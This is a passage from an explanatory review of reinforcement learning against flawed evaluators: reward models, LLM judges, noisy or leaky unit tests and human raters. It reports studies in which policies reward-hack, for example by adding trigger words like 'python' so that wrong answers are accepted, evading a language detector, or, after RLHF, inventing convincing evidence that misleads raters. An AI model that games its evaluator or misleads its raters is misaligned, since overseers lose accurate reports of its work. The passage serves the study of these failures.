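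Two different outcomes from the same starting point do not prove that an evaluator's accuracy depends on quality. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter agents to predict as well as act. Depending on the random seed, a run either did well or got stuck producing well-formatted predictions while learning almost nothing about the task. The paper presents two stable outcomes as a hypothesis, since the evidence comes from six runs.

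The fourth premise is also hard to satisfy, because a policy can cross a threshold for reasons unrelated to the evaluator's average verdict. Rad and colleagues point out that a finite group of samples adds random fluctuations, which shrink only with the square root of the group's size. In example A, these fluctuations could move a policy from 19% to 21%, or back again. A little training on correct demonstrations could raise it past the threshold more reliably.

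Learning from other prompts can help too. Lv and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, reversed every reward on 40% of the training questions, so J was −1 on those questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. This may be because correct solutions to different problems share methods, while wrong ones have less in common, so what the model learned from the other 60% outweighed the effect of the reversed rewards. When 50% of the questions had reversed rewards, the model learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at only 30%.

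### Comparisons within one prompt

GRPO compares each output only with others for the same prompt. An evaluator's J measured over a whole dataset also reflects differences between prompts, which can hide a trap or make one appear where there is none.

The table shows two invented judges. Each grades equal numbers of outputs for an easy prompt and a hard one.

| Judge | Prompt | Policy is right | TPR | FPR | J |
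|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | easy | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| First | hard | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| First | both together | 50% | 82% | 18% | 0.64 |
| Second | easy | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0.2 |
| Second | hard | 10% | 90% | 70% | 0.2 |
| Second | both together | 50% | 54% | 66% | −0.12 |

The first judge looks good overall, but it only distinguishes the easy prompt from the hard one, so GRPO cannot use it to improve the policy. The second looks harmful overall because it is lenient on the hard prompt and strict on the easy one, but it favours correct outputs within each prompt, so GRPO would improve the policy on both.

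Real evaluators show the first pattern. In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet's pairwise accuracy on factual questions was 85.5% when the two answers could come from different questions and 73.5% when both came from the same one. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a predictor given only each task's difficulty, and nothing about the agent's attempt, reached 94.5% over all pairs and exactly 50% within tasks.

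*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) expresses the overall figure as a weighted average:

overall accuracy = λ × accuracy within prompts + (1 − λ) × accuracy between prompts

where λ is the share of pairs in which both outputs answer the same prompt. This share is usually tiny. With 100 prompts, each with four correct and four wrong outputs, there are 1,600 such pairs among 160,000, so λ is 1%. The overall accuracy then says almost nothing about the comparisons that GRPO makes.

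A better measure compares correct and wrong outputs within each prompt. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) did this for a reward based on a teacher model's judgement of whether an answer was indistinguishable from a reference source. In four domains, correct outputs had a higher average reward than wrong ones on 71% to 90% of the prompts that had both. On most of the rest, wrong outputs had the higher average, although with eight outputs per prompt some of those reversals must be due to chance.

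A policy can therefore be above the threshold on some prompts and below it on others. Training would then improve it on the first group and worsen it on the second, and its average score might hardly change.

### Stagnation without a trap

Weak policies also fail to improve for reasons unrelated to how the evaluator's errors vary. The most basic is that the policy never produces a correct output. In Rad and colleagues' law, dp/dt is zero when p is 1, whatever the value of J, because training has nothing correct to reinforce. In practice, a policy that is rarely correct can also fail to improve. If it is right 1% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight outputs contain no correct one.

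When all eight outputs in a group are wrong, a policy trained with a perfect evaluator learns nothing from them. An evaluator with a false positive rate of 10% accepts at least one of the eight 57% of the time, and GRPO then reinforces an arbitrary mistake. In both cases the policy has too few correct outputs to learn from, but with the flawed evaluator it keeps changing, which makes it easier to blame the evaluator for the lack of progress.

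Groups without any signal are common. For *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) sampled 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Even with the most flexible of four checkers, about 65% of the groups had eight identical verdicts, compared with the 9% expected if all the problems had been equally hard. The model probably failed all eight times in most of these groups, since it was right only about a quarter of the time overall.

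One way to tell this problem from a trap is to replace the evaluator with a perfect one. If the policy still doesn't improve, the evaluator was not the cause. Another is to change the starting policy, as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) did with three versions of a model that had different initial chances of producing the target behaviour. This test can't separate the two explanations on its own, because a model that starts with more correct outputs should improve in either case.

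A short training run can also make slow progress look like none. Under Rad and colleagues' law, a policy that starts at 5% takes about 15 times as long to reach 50% with an evaluator whose TPR is 0.55 and FPR is 0.45 as with a perfect evaluator. If it starts at 1%, it takes about 27 times as long. The policy would eventually reach 50% because J is positive throughout, but a developer who stopped after the usual number of steps would see an almost flat learning curve.

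El Mansouri and colleagues' results with random errors may partly reflect this. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B scored 52.2% after training with clean rewards, 39.5% after equally long training with a J of 0.7, and 24.9% with a J of 0.3. Llama-3.2-3B lost less than two points under the same conditions, so the size of the effect varies greatly between models.

Those runs also had a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. A penalty of this kind can stop a policy early even if training continues forever. In El Mansouri and colleagues' idealised version of GRPO, the policy comes to rest where

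odds of a correct output = starting odds × e^(J/(βσ))

and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1, the policy starts at 5%, and the evaluator makes both kinds of error equally often. The policy then ends up close to 100% with a perfect evaluator, at 96% with a J of 0.3, and at 28% with a J of 0.1. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a fixed, positive J the policy always ends above its starting point, but lower than it would with clean rewards. Rad and colleagues found the same for their version of the law, and showed that there is only one resting point.

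A developer can test for this by weakening the penalty. A policy with a positive J will then rise further, while a trapped one will fall. With a strong penalty, the two are hard to tell apart. If β is 1 in example A, a policy that starts at 15%, below the threshold, settles at 14.3%, and one that starts at 25%, above it, settles at 26.2%. Ordinary variation between runs could easily hide both changes.

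Convincing evidence of a trap would require a weaker and a stronger version of the same policy, both able to produce some correct outputs on the same prompts. Experimenters would train both for a long time against the same evaluator, without a KL penalty, and measure J within each prompt. The weaker version would have to fail to improve while the stronger one improved, and both would have to improve when trained against a perfect evaluator. No published experiment seems to have combined these conditions.

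## Reward models and human raters as the policy changes

In the last section's two examples, J depended only on how often the policy is right. For reward models and human raters, J can also depend on the style of the policy's outputs, because a change in style can change the evaluator's error rate even when the policy gets no better or worse at the task.

### Covariate shift

A reward model learns from comparisons between outputs of an earlier policy, usually the one that training starts from. It then scores the outputs of a policy that keeps moving away from that starting point. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, which means that the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not. In summarization, for example, the policy changes which summaries the reward model has to score, but people's preference between any two given summaries stays the same.

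*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that covariate shift does lasting damage when the reward model is also misspecified, meaning that none of its parameter settings matches human preferences everywhere.

Suppose the true quality of a summary is 2x − x², where x is its length in hundreds of words, so quality peaks at 100 words. The reward model can only represent quality as a straight-line function of length. The table shows the best-fitting line for each of three policies, whose summary lengths are spread evenly over different ranges. The last column shows how well the line fitted to the first policy's summaries fits each policy's summaries.

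| Policy's summaries | Slope of the best line | Pairs the first policy's line ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 words | +1 | 100% |
| 50–150 words | 0 | 50% |
| 100–200 words | −1 | 0% |

A reward model fitted to the short summaries learns that longer is better. Training against it then pushes the policy past 100 words, where longer is worse. More comparisons of short summaries would only confirm the slope of +1. A reward model that could represent curves would recover the true formula from enough short summaries alone, and the shift to longer summaries would then do no harm.

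The same reasoning covers any misspecified reward model. Let θ stand for its parameters and L(θ) for its average loss on the current policy's outputs. Unlimited comparisons from the starting policy lead to θ_start, the best parameters for that policy. The current policy needs θ_now, the parameters that minimise L. By definition,

L(θ_start) ≥ L(θ_now)

and the two sides are typically equal only before the first update. More data from the starting policy doesn't close the gap. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) may miss the best policy even with unlimited data and training.

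The argument doesn't establish how large the gap is, and modern reward models can fit functions far more complex than a straight line. But they learn from limited data, so they can also misjudge kinds of output they have rarely seen.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give an upper limit on the damage:

average error on current outputs ≤ C × root-mean-square error on the training data

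C is 1 if the current outputs are distributed like the reward model's training data, and it grows as the two distributions move apart. If one kind of output makes up 1% of that data and half of the current policy's outputs, C is about 5. A reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on its training data, on a scale from 0 to 1, could then be off by an average of 0.5 on the current policy's outputs if all its error fell on that 1%.

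Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made this kind of failure measurable by replacing human raters with a large "gold" reward model and training policies against smaller reward models that imitate it. A policy's score from the smaller model can keep rising while its gold score levels off or falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

New human comparisons of the current policy's outputs would address the shift directly, but they take time and money. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old comparisons, counting each pair of responses A and B according to how likely the current policy is to write them:

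weight = (P_now(A) × P_now(B)) / (P_start(A) × P_start(B))

A pair of outputs, A and B, counts six times in training the reward model if the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write A and twice as likely to write B. With enough data, a reward model trained this way does as well on the current policy's outputs as any reward model of the same form could.

The method needs old comparisons between outputs that resemble the new ones. In the summary example, the first policy never writes more than 100 words, so no weighting could show that longer summaries are worse. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so the weights are always defined in theory, but a finite dataset may contain nothing like what the policy now writes. Very large weights also make the estimate noisy.

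Ackermann and colleagues first tried the method on a toy problem with a two-dimensional action and a very small neural network as the reward model. With the original reward model, the true reward rose and then fell. After two rounds of reweighted retraining, the policy came close to the optimum.

They then trained language models to summarise posts, using a gold reward model in place of people. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary. The corrected version trained in three stages and refitted the reward model before the second and third.

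| Starting model | Standard training | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |

The Pythia 1B figures are averages of three runs, and the others come from single runs. On a chatbot task, the gains were just over 3 points.

The weights may contribute little to this improvement. Ackermann and colleagues limited the noise by raising the weights to the power 0.001, which leaves them almost equal. A pair that the current policy is a million times less likely to write keeps about 99% of its weight.

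They also changed the KL penalty to keep the policy in each stage close to where the previous stage ended, rather than to the original starting point. In a single-run comparison on Pythia 1B, standard training won 59.6% of the time, standard training with the new penalty 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. The new penalty alone accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The remaining 4.2 points are about as large as the spread among single runs with different weight settings, whose win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.4%.

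### Correct rankings that teach slowly

A reward model that ranks the current policy's outputs well may still not improve the policy much. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for one starting policy, Pythia-2.8B, varying how many of the training prompts came with pairs of the policy's own outputs. The remaining prompts came with outputs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They used an existing reward model as the ground truth.

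| Prompts with the policy's own outputs | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

A benchmark built from UltraFeedback would score the last reward model highest, although it is the worst at ranking the policy's own outputs. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy were poor at training policies. They also tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy's score rises but the true quality of its outputs does not.

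*Reward variance* measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the outputs a policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

variance^(−1/3)

so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. Accuracy doesn't enter the formula, because it depends only on the order of the scores and not on the distances between them.

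To test this, they compressed the ground-truth reward's scores without changing their order. The compressed reward had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111, and the policy improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. Even the original ground-truth reward, with a variance of 0.256, did worse than one of the trained reward models for the first couple of passes through the data. Over longer runs, however, progress with a trained reward model levels off sooner than with the ground truth and may reverse.

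These runs used RLOO, which compares each output's reward with the rewards of the other outputs for the same prompt but does not divide by their standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would cancel a uniform shrinking of the reward differences, so the effect should be weaker with GRPO.

Because reward variance depends on what the policy is likely to write, the same reward model can suit one starting policy and not another. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, A and B, and a reward model gives 1 to A and 0 to everything else. One policy writes A 20% of the time and practically never writes B, so the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Another writes B 20% of the time and A once in 10,000 attempts, so the variance is about 0.0001. The policies are equally good, but only the first can learn quickly from this reward model.

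Razin and colleagues confirmed this with four public reward models and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama families. The reward model that produced the largest true improvement differed between policies. High variance alone was not enough. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its score the most, but it was inaccurate, so true quality did not rise to match.

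A reward model built for strong policies could cause the same problem for a weak one. If the reward model separates good answers from excellent ones but gives all poor answers about the same low score, a policy that writes mostly poor answers gets little guidance. The policy would improve slowly, but it wouldn't get stuck, because better answers would still tend to score slightly higher.

Accuracy also counts all ranking mistakes as equally harmful. A follow-up paper, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), shows that the harm depends on the policy. Scoring an output wrongly matters little if the policy rarely produces it, or if the score is still below the policy's average. But the guarantee for rare outputs weakens exponentially with the length of training, so it does not rule out wrongly scored outputs that start rare and come to dominate in a long run.

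Shang and colleagues also found that a mediocre output can hold back a policy's progress even if the reward model scores that output correctly. In one simulation, the best output earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. When the mediocre output was much more likely at the start, the policy shifted nearly all its probability to it and stalled there. When the reward model wrongly scored the mediocre output −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

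A reward model that overrates a common bad output can delay a policy's improvement in the same way, even if it scores the best output higher. Weak policies are especially at risk because they often write bad outputs and rarely write excellent ones. The delay can be arbitrarily long, so the policy could appear permanently stuck during a normal training run.

A reward model's accuracy is a weak predictor of how much a language model improves when trained with it. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. For every language model, the rank correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the true improvement stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. A version of accuracy that ignored mistakes unlikely to matter usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation did not exceed 0.4 either.

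### Judges followed through training

Two studies from late 2026 tracked policies trained on a judge's verdicts and reached different results. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied creative writing. Each policy wrote two stories per prompt, a judge chose the better one, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like it. Some judges reasoned before choosing, while others gave only a verdict. A larger gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the judges' training labels and rated the policies.

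On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the verdict-only judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The table shows the four comparisons that used 4-billion-parameter judges. The ratings are Elo scores, where a 100-point lead means a win rate of about 64%.

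| Policy size | Lead of the policy trained by the verdict-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The more accurate judge did worse for the larger policies, and the gap grew with policy size. The smallest policy was the exception, though its interval includes zero. Under the reasoning judge, the 8B policy's rating peaked at around step 130 of about 460 and the 4B policy's at around step 320, while the two smallest policies peaked near the end. Stronger policies may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, which would resemble the plateau in example B, but the study did not establish the cause.

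More training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful for training policies. A reasoning judge that agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. Large differences in accuracy still mattered. The same models were far less accurate before any judge training, and the policies they trained at that stage reached lower peaks than those trained by the judges.

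The comparison has two weaknesses. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference in results. The gold judge also gives only verdicts and belongs to the same model family, so it may share the verdict-only judges' preferences. When a different, larger judge compared the policies' stories, it preferred the verdict-only side's in 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only side's best-rated policy opened with the same line, which suggests the gold judge was missing something too.

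By contrast, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) found in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that their judge stayed reliable during training. FuturixAI, where they work, built the judge, a 26-billion-parameter model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 answers from four other models, so that about 80% of answers scored 0.8 should be correct, and then froze it. They trained a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems for 100 steps of GRPO. An exact checker recorded whether each of the 25,600 answers in a run was correct, without affecting the reward.

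The judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy did not learn to inflate the score. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, and the judge was reasonably good at these comparisons. When only one of eight answers was correct, it ranked that answer first 59.3% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. The policy's score on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on the exact checker's verdicts and 72.8% for random rewards.

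The setup was favourable because the judge was about 15 times as large as the policy, the problems had definite answers, and the policy had little time to drift in 100 steps. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each condition only once.

The judge did worse when the policy trained only on the 1,758 problems it had mostly failed at the start. The judge's average predicted probability of correctness was 0.28, but 17% of the answers were correct. At an acceptance threshold of 0.5, its TPR was 65% and its FPR was 9% to 10%, so J was about 0.55. After 50 steps, the policy scored 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for a policy trained with the exact checker. This difference could be due to chance.

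This fits the finding that judges miss more correct answers on hard problems. But J was still well above zero, and the policy improved. The false positive rate stayed level during the run, so the judge was less reliable because the problems were harder, rather than because the policy had learned to produce wrong answers that the judge would accept.

### Human raters

A policy can also change how often people misjudge it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people grade the outputs of two small language models before and after RLHF. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other wrote programs, which ten students had ten minutes to test. The raters did not know which version of a model they were grading.

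| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs approved | All verdicts that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The column for wrong outputs includes only questions and problems that both versions got wrong, so a change in difficulty does not explain the rise. Assuming half the answers to the questions were right both before and after training, the raters' J fell from 0.14 to −0.17 with the task-specific reward model and from 0.18 to 0.04 with the general one.

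The raters made more mistakes after RLHF because the outputs had become more persuasive, while the models' accuracy had barely improved. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards it argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

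Whether ordinary RLHF has this effect is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that it cut the passages so short that the model could only guess at the answers to 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check it.

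Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passages and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original setup. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn, but the choice of model or prompt also seems to affect whether training lowers its accuracy.

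Wen's team defended the setup as realistic in a reply printed with another version of the critique. They argued that many developers cut long inputs to save computing power, and that real raters don't have time to check a long article either.

The critique weakens the claim that standard RLHF produces misleading models, but it does not weaken the measurements of the raters, who could consult the passages and still approved more wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also found that inputs were shortened in about 30% of the programming problems, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that task.

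## Training against flawed checkers and judges

Deliberately planting errors in an evaluator shows most clearly how they affect training. Egashira and colleagues did this with arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A flawed checker supplied the rewards, while an exact one measured the policy's true accuracy. They trained two models without instruction tuning, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. At each step, the policy wrote four answers to each of 64 new problems.

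The checker's errors were random in some runs and depended on the output in others. In those other runs, the checker might reject correct answers that used a common LaTeX formatting code, accept wrong answers close to the right one, or accept any answer containing a certain word. The table shows how often the trained models were right on 500 test problems.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
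|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formatting code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

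Random errors and wrongful rejections mostly delayed learning, although OLMo3-7B still ended well below the result it reached with the exact checker when half its correct answers were rejected. Accepting near misses or "Certainly" made learning plateau, and accepting "python" made the policy collapse. The pattern was the same across three random seeds and in the larger OLMo3-32B.

The plateaus may overstate how much the model learned from the flawed checkers. These scores come from sampling with the same randomness as in training, and the untrained Qwen model was already right 53.3% of the time when Egashira and colleagues sampled it less randomly. Much of its rise to between 64% and 69% could therefore reflect more consistent answers rather than better arithmetic.

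### How the error rates moved

When the checker accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every answer then received full marks, so the policy had nothing left to learn from. Something similar can happen with an LLM judge. Late in one run described in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight responses received full marks in 41.2% of prompt groups, though some of those responses may have deserved them.

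By contrast, false rejections became less common during training. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen soon learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. The false rejection rate fell quickly, and both models learned the arithmetic. J was close to zero at the start of these runs, but the policy could still learn because the checker accepted a few correct answers and no wrong ones.

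The collapse with "python" is harder to explain because that checker still accepted every correct answer, so J could never fall below zero, and the law based on J alone predicts no decline. Egashira and colleagues found the reason in the outputs. With "Certainly", the model just put the word before its usual working, but with "python" it wrote Python-like code that was never run and then made up the result.

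A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers are in Python style and 2% of those are right, while 20% of its ordinary answers are right. The checker accepts all the Python-style answers but only a fifth of the ordinary ones, so training favours the Python style. As that style becomes more common, accuracy falls from 18% towards 2%, even though the checker's FPR is only 12% and its J is 0.88 at the start. The law doesn't predict this because it assumes each output's probability can change separately, whereas a language model learns patterns that affect right and wrong answers together.

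The same reasoning applies when the word works only some of the time. If it gets a wrong answer accepted with probability p, ordinary answers earn more reward once their accuracy passes roughly p. Using a word that works half the time therefore earns more than answering normally for a policy that is right 20% of the time, but less for one that is right 60% of the time.

Egashira and colleagues tested two such probabilities with "python". At 80%, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. The Qwen model got worse at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the result was close to that of training with the exact checker. The models apparently became good enough at ordinary arithmetic before the bad habit became common.

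### What the policy already does

Egashira and colleagues then asked which false rewards are dangerous. They repeated the experiment on OLMo3-7B with about 60 three-word phrases that already appeared in 5% to 15% of its outputs, using a different phrase in each run. For each phrase they calculated a *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that outputs containing the phrase would receive from an exact checker. It is positive if those outputs are better than average. The table gives four examples.

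| Phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that were associated with good answers led to plateaus, whether they were common or rare. "To the result" is natural to write while adding numbers, so the policy could use it constantly and still do the sum. Phrases that were associated with bad answers led to collapse if they were common at the start. For example, "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt without answering.

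Rare phrases that accompanied bad answers did little harm and became rarer. The flawed checker still gave full marks whenever they appeared, so they presumably became rarer because correct answers without them spread faster.

What the policy tends to write at the start of training therefore matters as much as the checker's rules. When Egashira and colleagues used the checker that accepted "python" to train a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model learned normally because it never wrote that word. The checker's measured FPR was 0% throughout, although the same flaw had ruined the other two models.

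Some flaws are also hard to exploit even if the policy encounters them repeatedly. When the checker accepted any answer within a certain length range, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and the flaw only delayed training. The main exception was a range around the length that the policy settled on anyway.

### A lower error rate with a worse result

A checker that makes fewer errors on the starting policy's answers can still lead to a less accurate trained policy. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer and changed it to accept only those that were too high, or only those that were too low. This one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers from the starting policy, but the policy trained with it was less accurate, especially with OLMo.

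The likely reason is that errors above and below the right answer offset each other. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the policy writes 92, 97, 103 and 108. A checker with a tolerance of 10% on both sides accepts all four, and their average is 100. A checker that tolerates only high answers accepts 103 and 108, so it trains the policy to overshoot. The FPR eventually approached 1 in both cases, but only the one-sided checker pushed the policy steadily away from the right answer.

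A developer who compared the two checkers before training, by error rate or by J, would have picked the worse one.

### Occasional exact verdicts

Since longer training can't be relied on to undo a plateau or a collapse, Egashira and colleagues also replaced the flawed checker with the exact one at regular intervals. For the two kinds of error that caused a plateau, using the exact checker every 10 steps was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For "python", the policy still collapsed at that rate, only a little more slowly, and preventing the collapse required the exact checker every second step.

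In most of these runs, the policy kept the rewarded habit but learned to combine it with correct working, and the flawed checker's FPR still went to 1. Once the flawed checker accepted everything, it no longer influenced the policy, which then learned only from the exact steps. This explains why the remedy works well for a habit that is compatible with good arithmetic and badly for one that replaces it.

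### Noisy tests and leaky tests

Other kinds of error harm policies much less. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained Qwen3-8B on short programming tasks and scored each program by the share of unit tests it passed. In their main experiment, they reversed every test result for some groups of 16 programs. With clean tests, the policy scored 89.0 out of 100 late in training. Reversing 20% of groups lowered the score by less than 1 point, 30% by about 2 points, and 40% by about 8. Because they used only 90 validation problems and a few runs at each error rate, the true losses could be several points larger.

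Reversing every result in a group is mild noise. It flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so if it happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one and keeps the correct sign whenever p is below one half. Reversing the results of individual programs does more harm at the same rate. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual reversals, 0.891 with whole-group reversals and 0.900 with clean tests. J is the same for both kinds of reversal, but with 16 programs per group, individual reversals put at least one error into 81% of groups.

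The reversals were also redrawn each time a task came up, so no wrong program earned a reward consistently. But a gap in a real test suite lets the same wrong program pass every time.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of such gaps. Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 programming tasks, using the original tests, about three per task, to reward one copy and a separate set of about 105 per task to reward the other. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps and chose the main comparisons in advance.

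The gaps inflated the rewards without visibly harming the policy. The copy trained on the original tests scored 8.4 points higher during training but finished only 0.2 points behind on new tasks (90% interval −0.4 to 0.7). The share of false positives among its accepted programs showed no clear increase, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang repeated the experiment with two models from other families, then ran those for 800 steps, and again found no growth in that share.

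About half of the false positives were programs that were actually wrong. The others had failed the larger test set for reasons such as faulty tests or invalid inputs. The real errors could in principle have harmed training, because in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, all the accepted programs were false positives, so the policy was being trained towards them alone.

The false positives probably didn't spread because there was no general trick to learn. On the task with the most persistent false positives, Zhang confirmed 55 wrong programs, all of them different, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. In the arithmetic experiments, one word worked on every problem, but here each gap in the tests needed its own mistake, which didn't help on other tasks.

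Zhang's policies also changed little. Even with the better tests, they gained only about 2 to 3 points on new tasks from the same collection, so there was little improvement for the gaps to reduce. A larger model or a much longer run might find patterns that these small models missed.

Gupta and Joshi reach a similar general conclusion in their survey, that the damage depends less on how often an evaluator is wrong than on whether the policy can find the error and reproduce it.

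### Weak judges and strong ones

By that standard, LLM judges are riskier than leaky tests, because one way of writing can mislead a judge on many prompts. In two more runs, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The policy, Qwen3-8B, started at 0.487. With a 30-billion-parameter judge it peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge it peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps, then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave kept rising.

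Even the policy trained with the weaker judge ended up better than it started, so this was a plateau followed by a decline rather than a trap. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, which suggests that the weaker one harmed the policy by accepting wrong ones. But there was only one run per judge, and each judge graded a different policy's programs, so differences in the policies' quality may explain part of the gap in the judges' precision.

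Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared more judges in *VerifyBench*, a benchmark of 2,000 answers, half of them correct, in which the judge sees a reference answer for each. They then used several of these judges to train Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics. Two that had scored well, Qwen3-4B (92.0%) and gpt-oss-20b (94.8%), produced clear gains. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the weaker judges, Qwen3-1.7B (81.1%) and Llama-3.2-3B (61.0%), left the policy worse than before.

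A second, harder set of answers may explain why Qwen3-1.7B did harm despite its fairly good benchmark score. The set contains 1,000 answers, 709 of them wrong, on which five strong judges had split three to two. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 51.5%, although rejecting everything would have scored 70.9%. Its J on this set could therefore be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.32. Qwen3-4B scored 72.4%, so its J was at least 0.05. If training pushed the policy towards contested answers like these, Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts could have become useless or misleading, while Qwen3-4B's would have kept some value. This is a guess, because Yan and colleagues didn't measure the judges on the policy's own outputs.

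Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) followed judges through training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, where a judge decided which items on a list of written criteria each answer met. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models graded the same answers without affecting the rewards.

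Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

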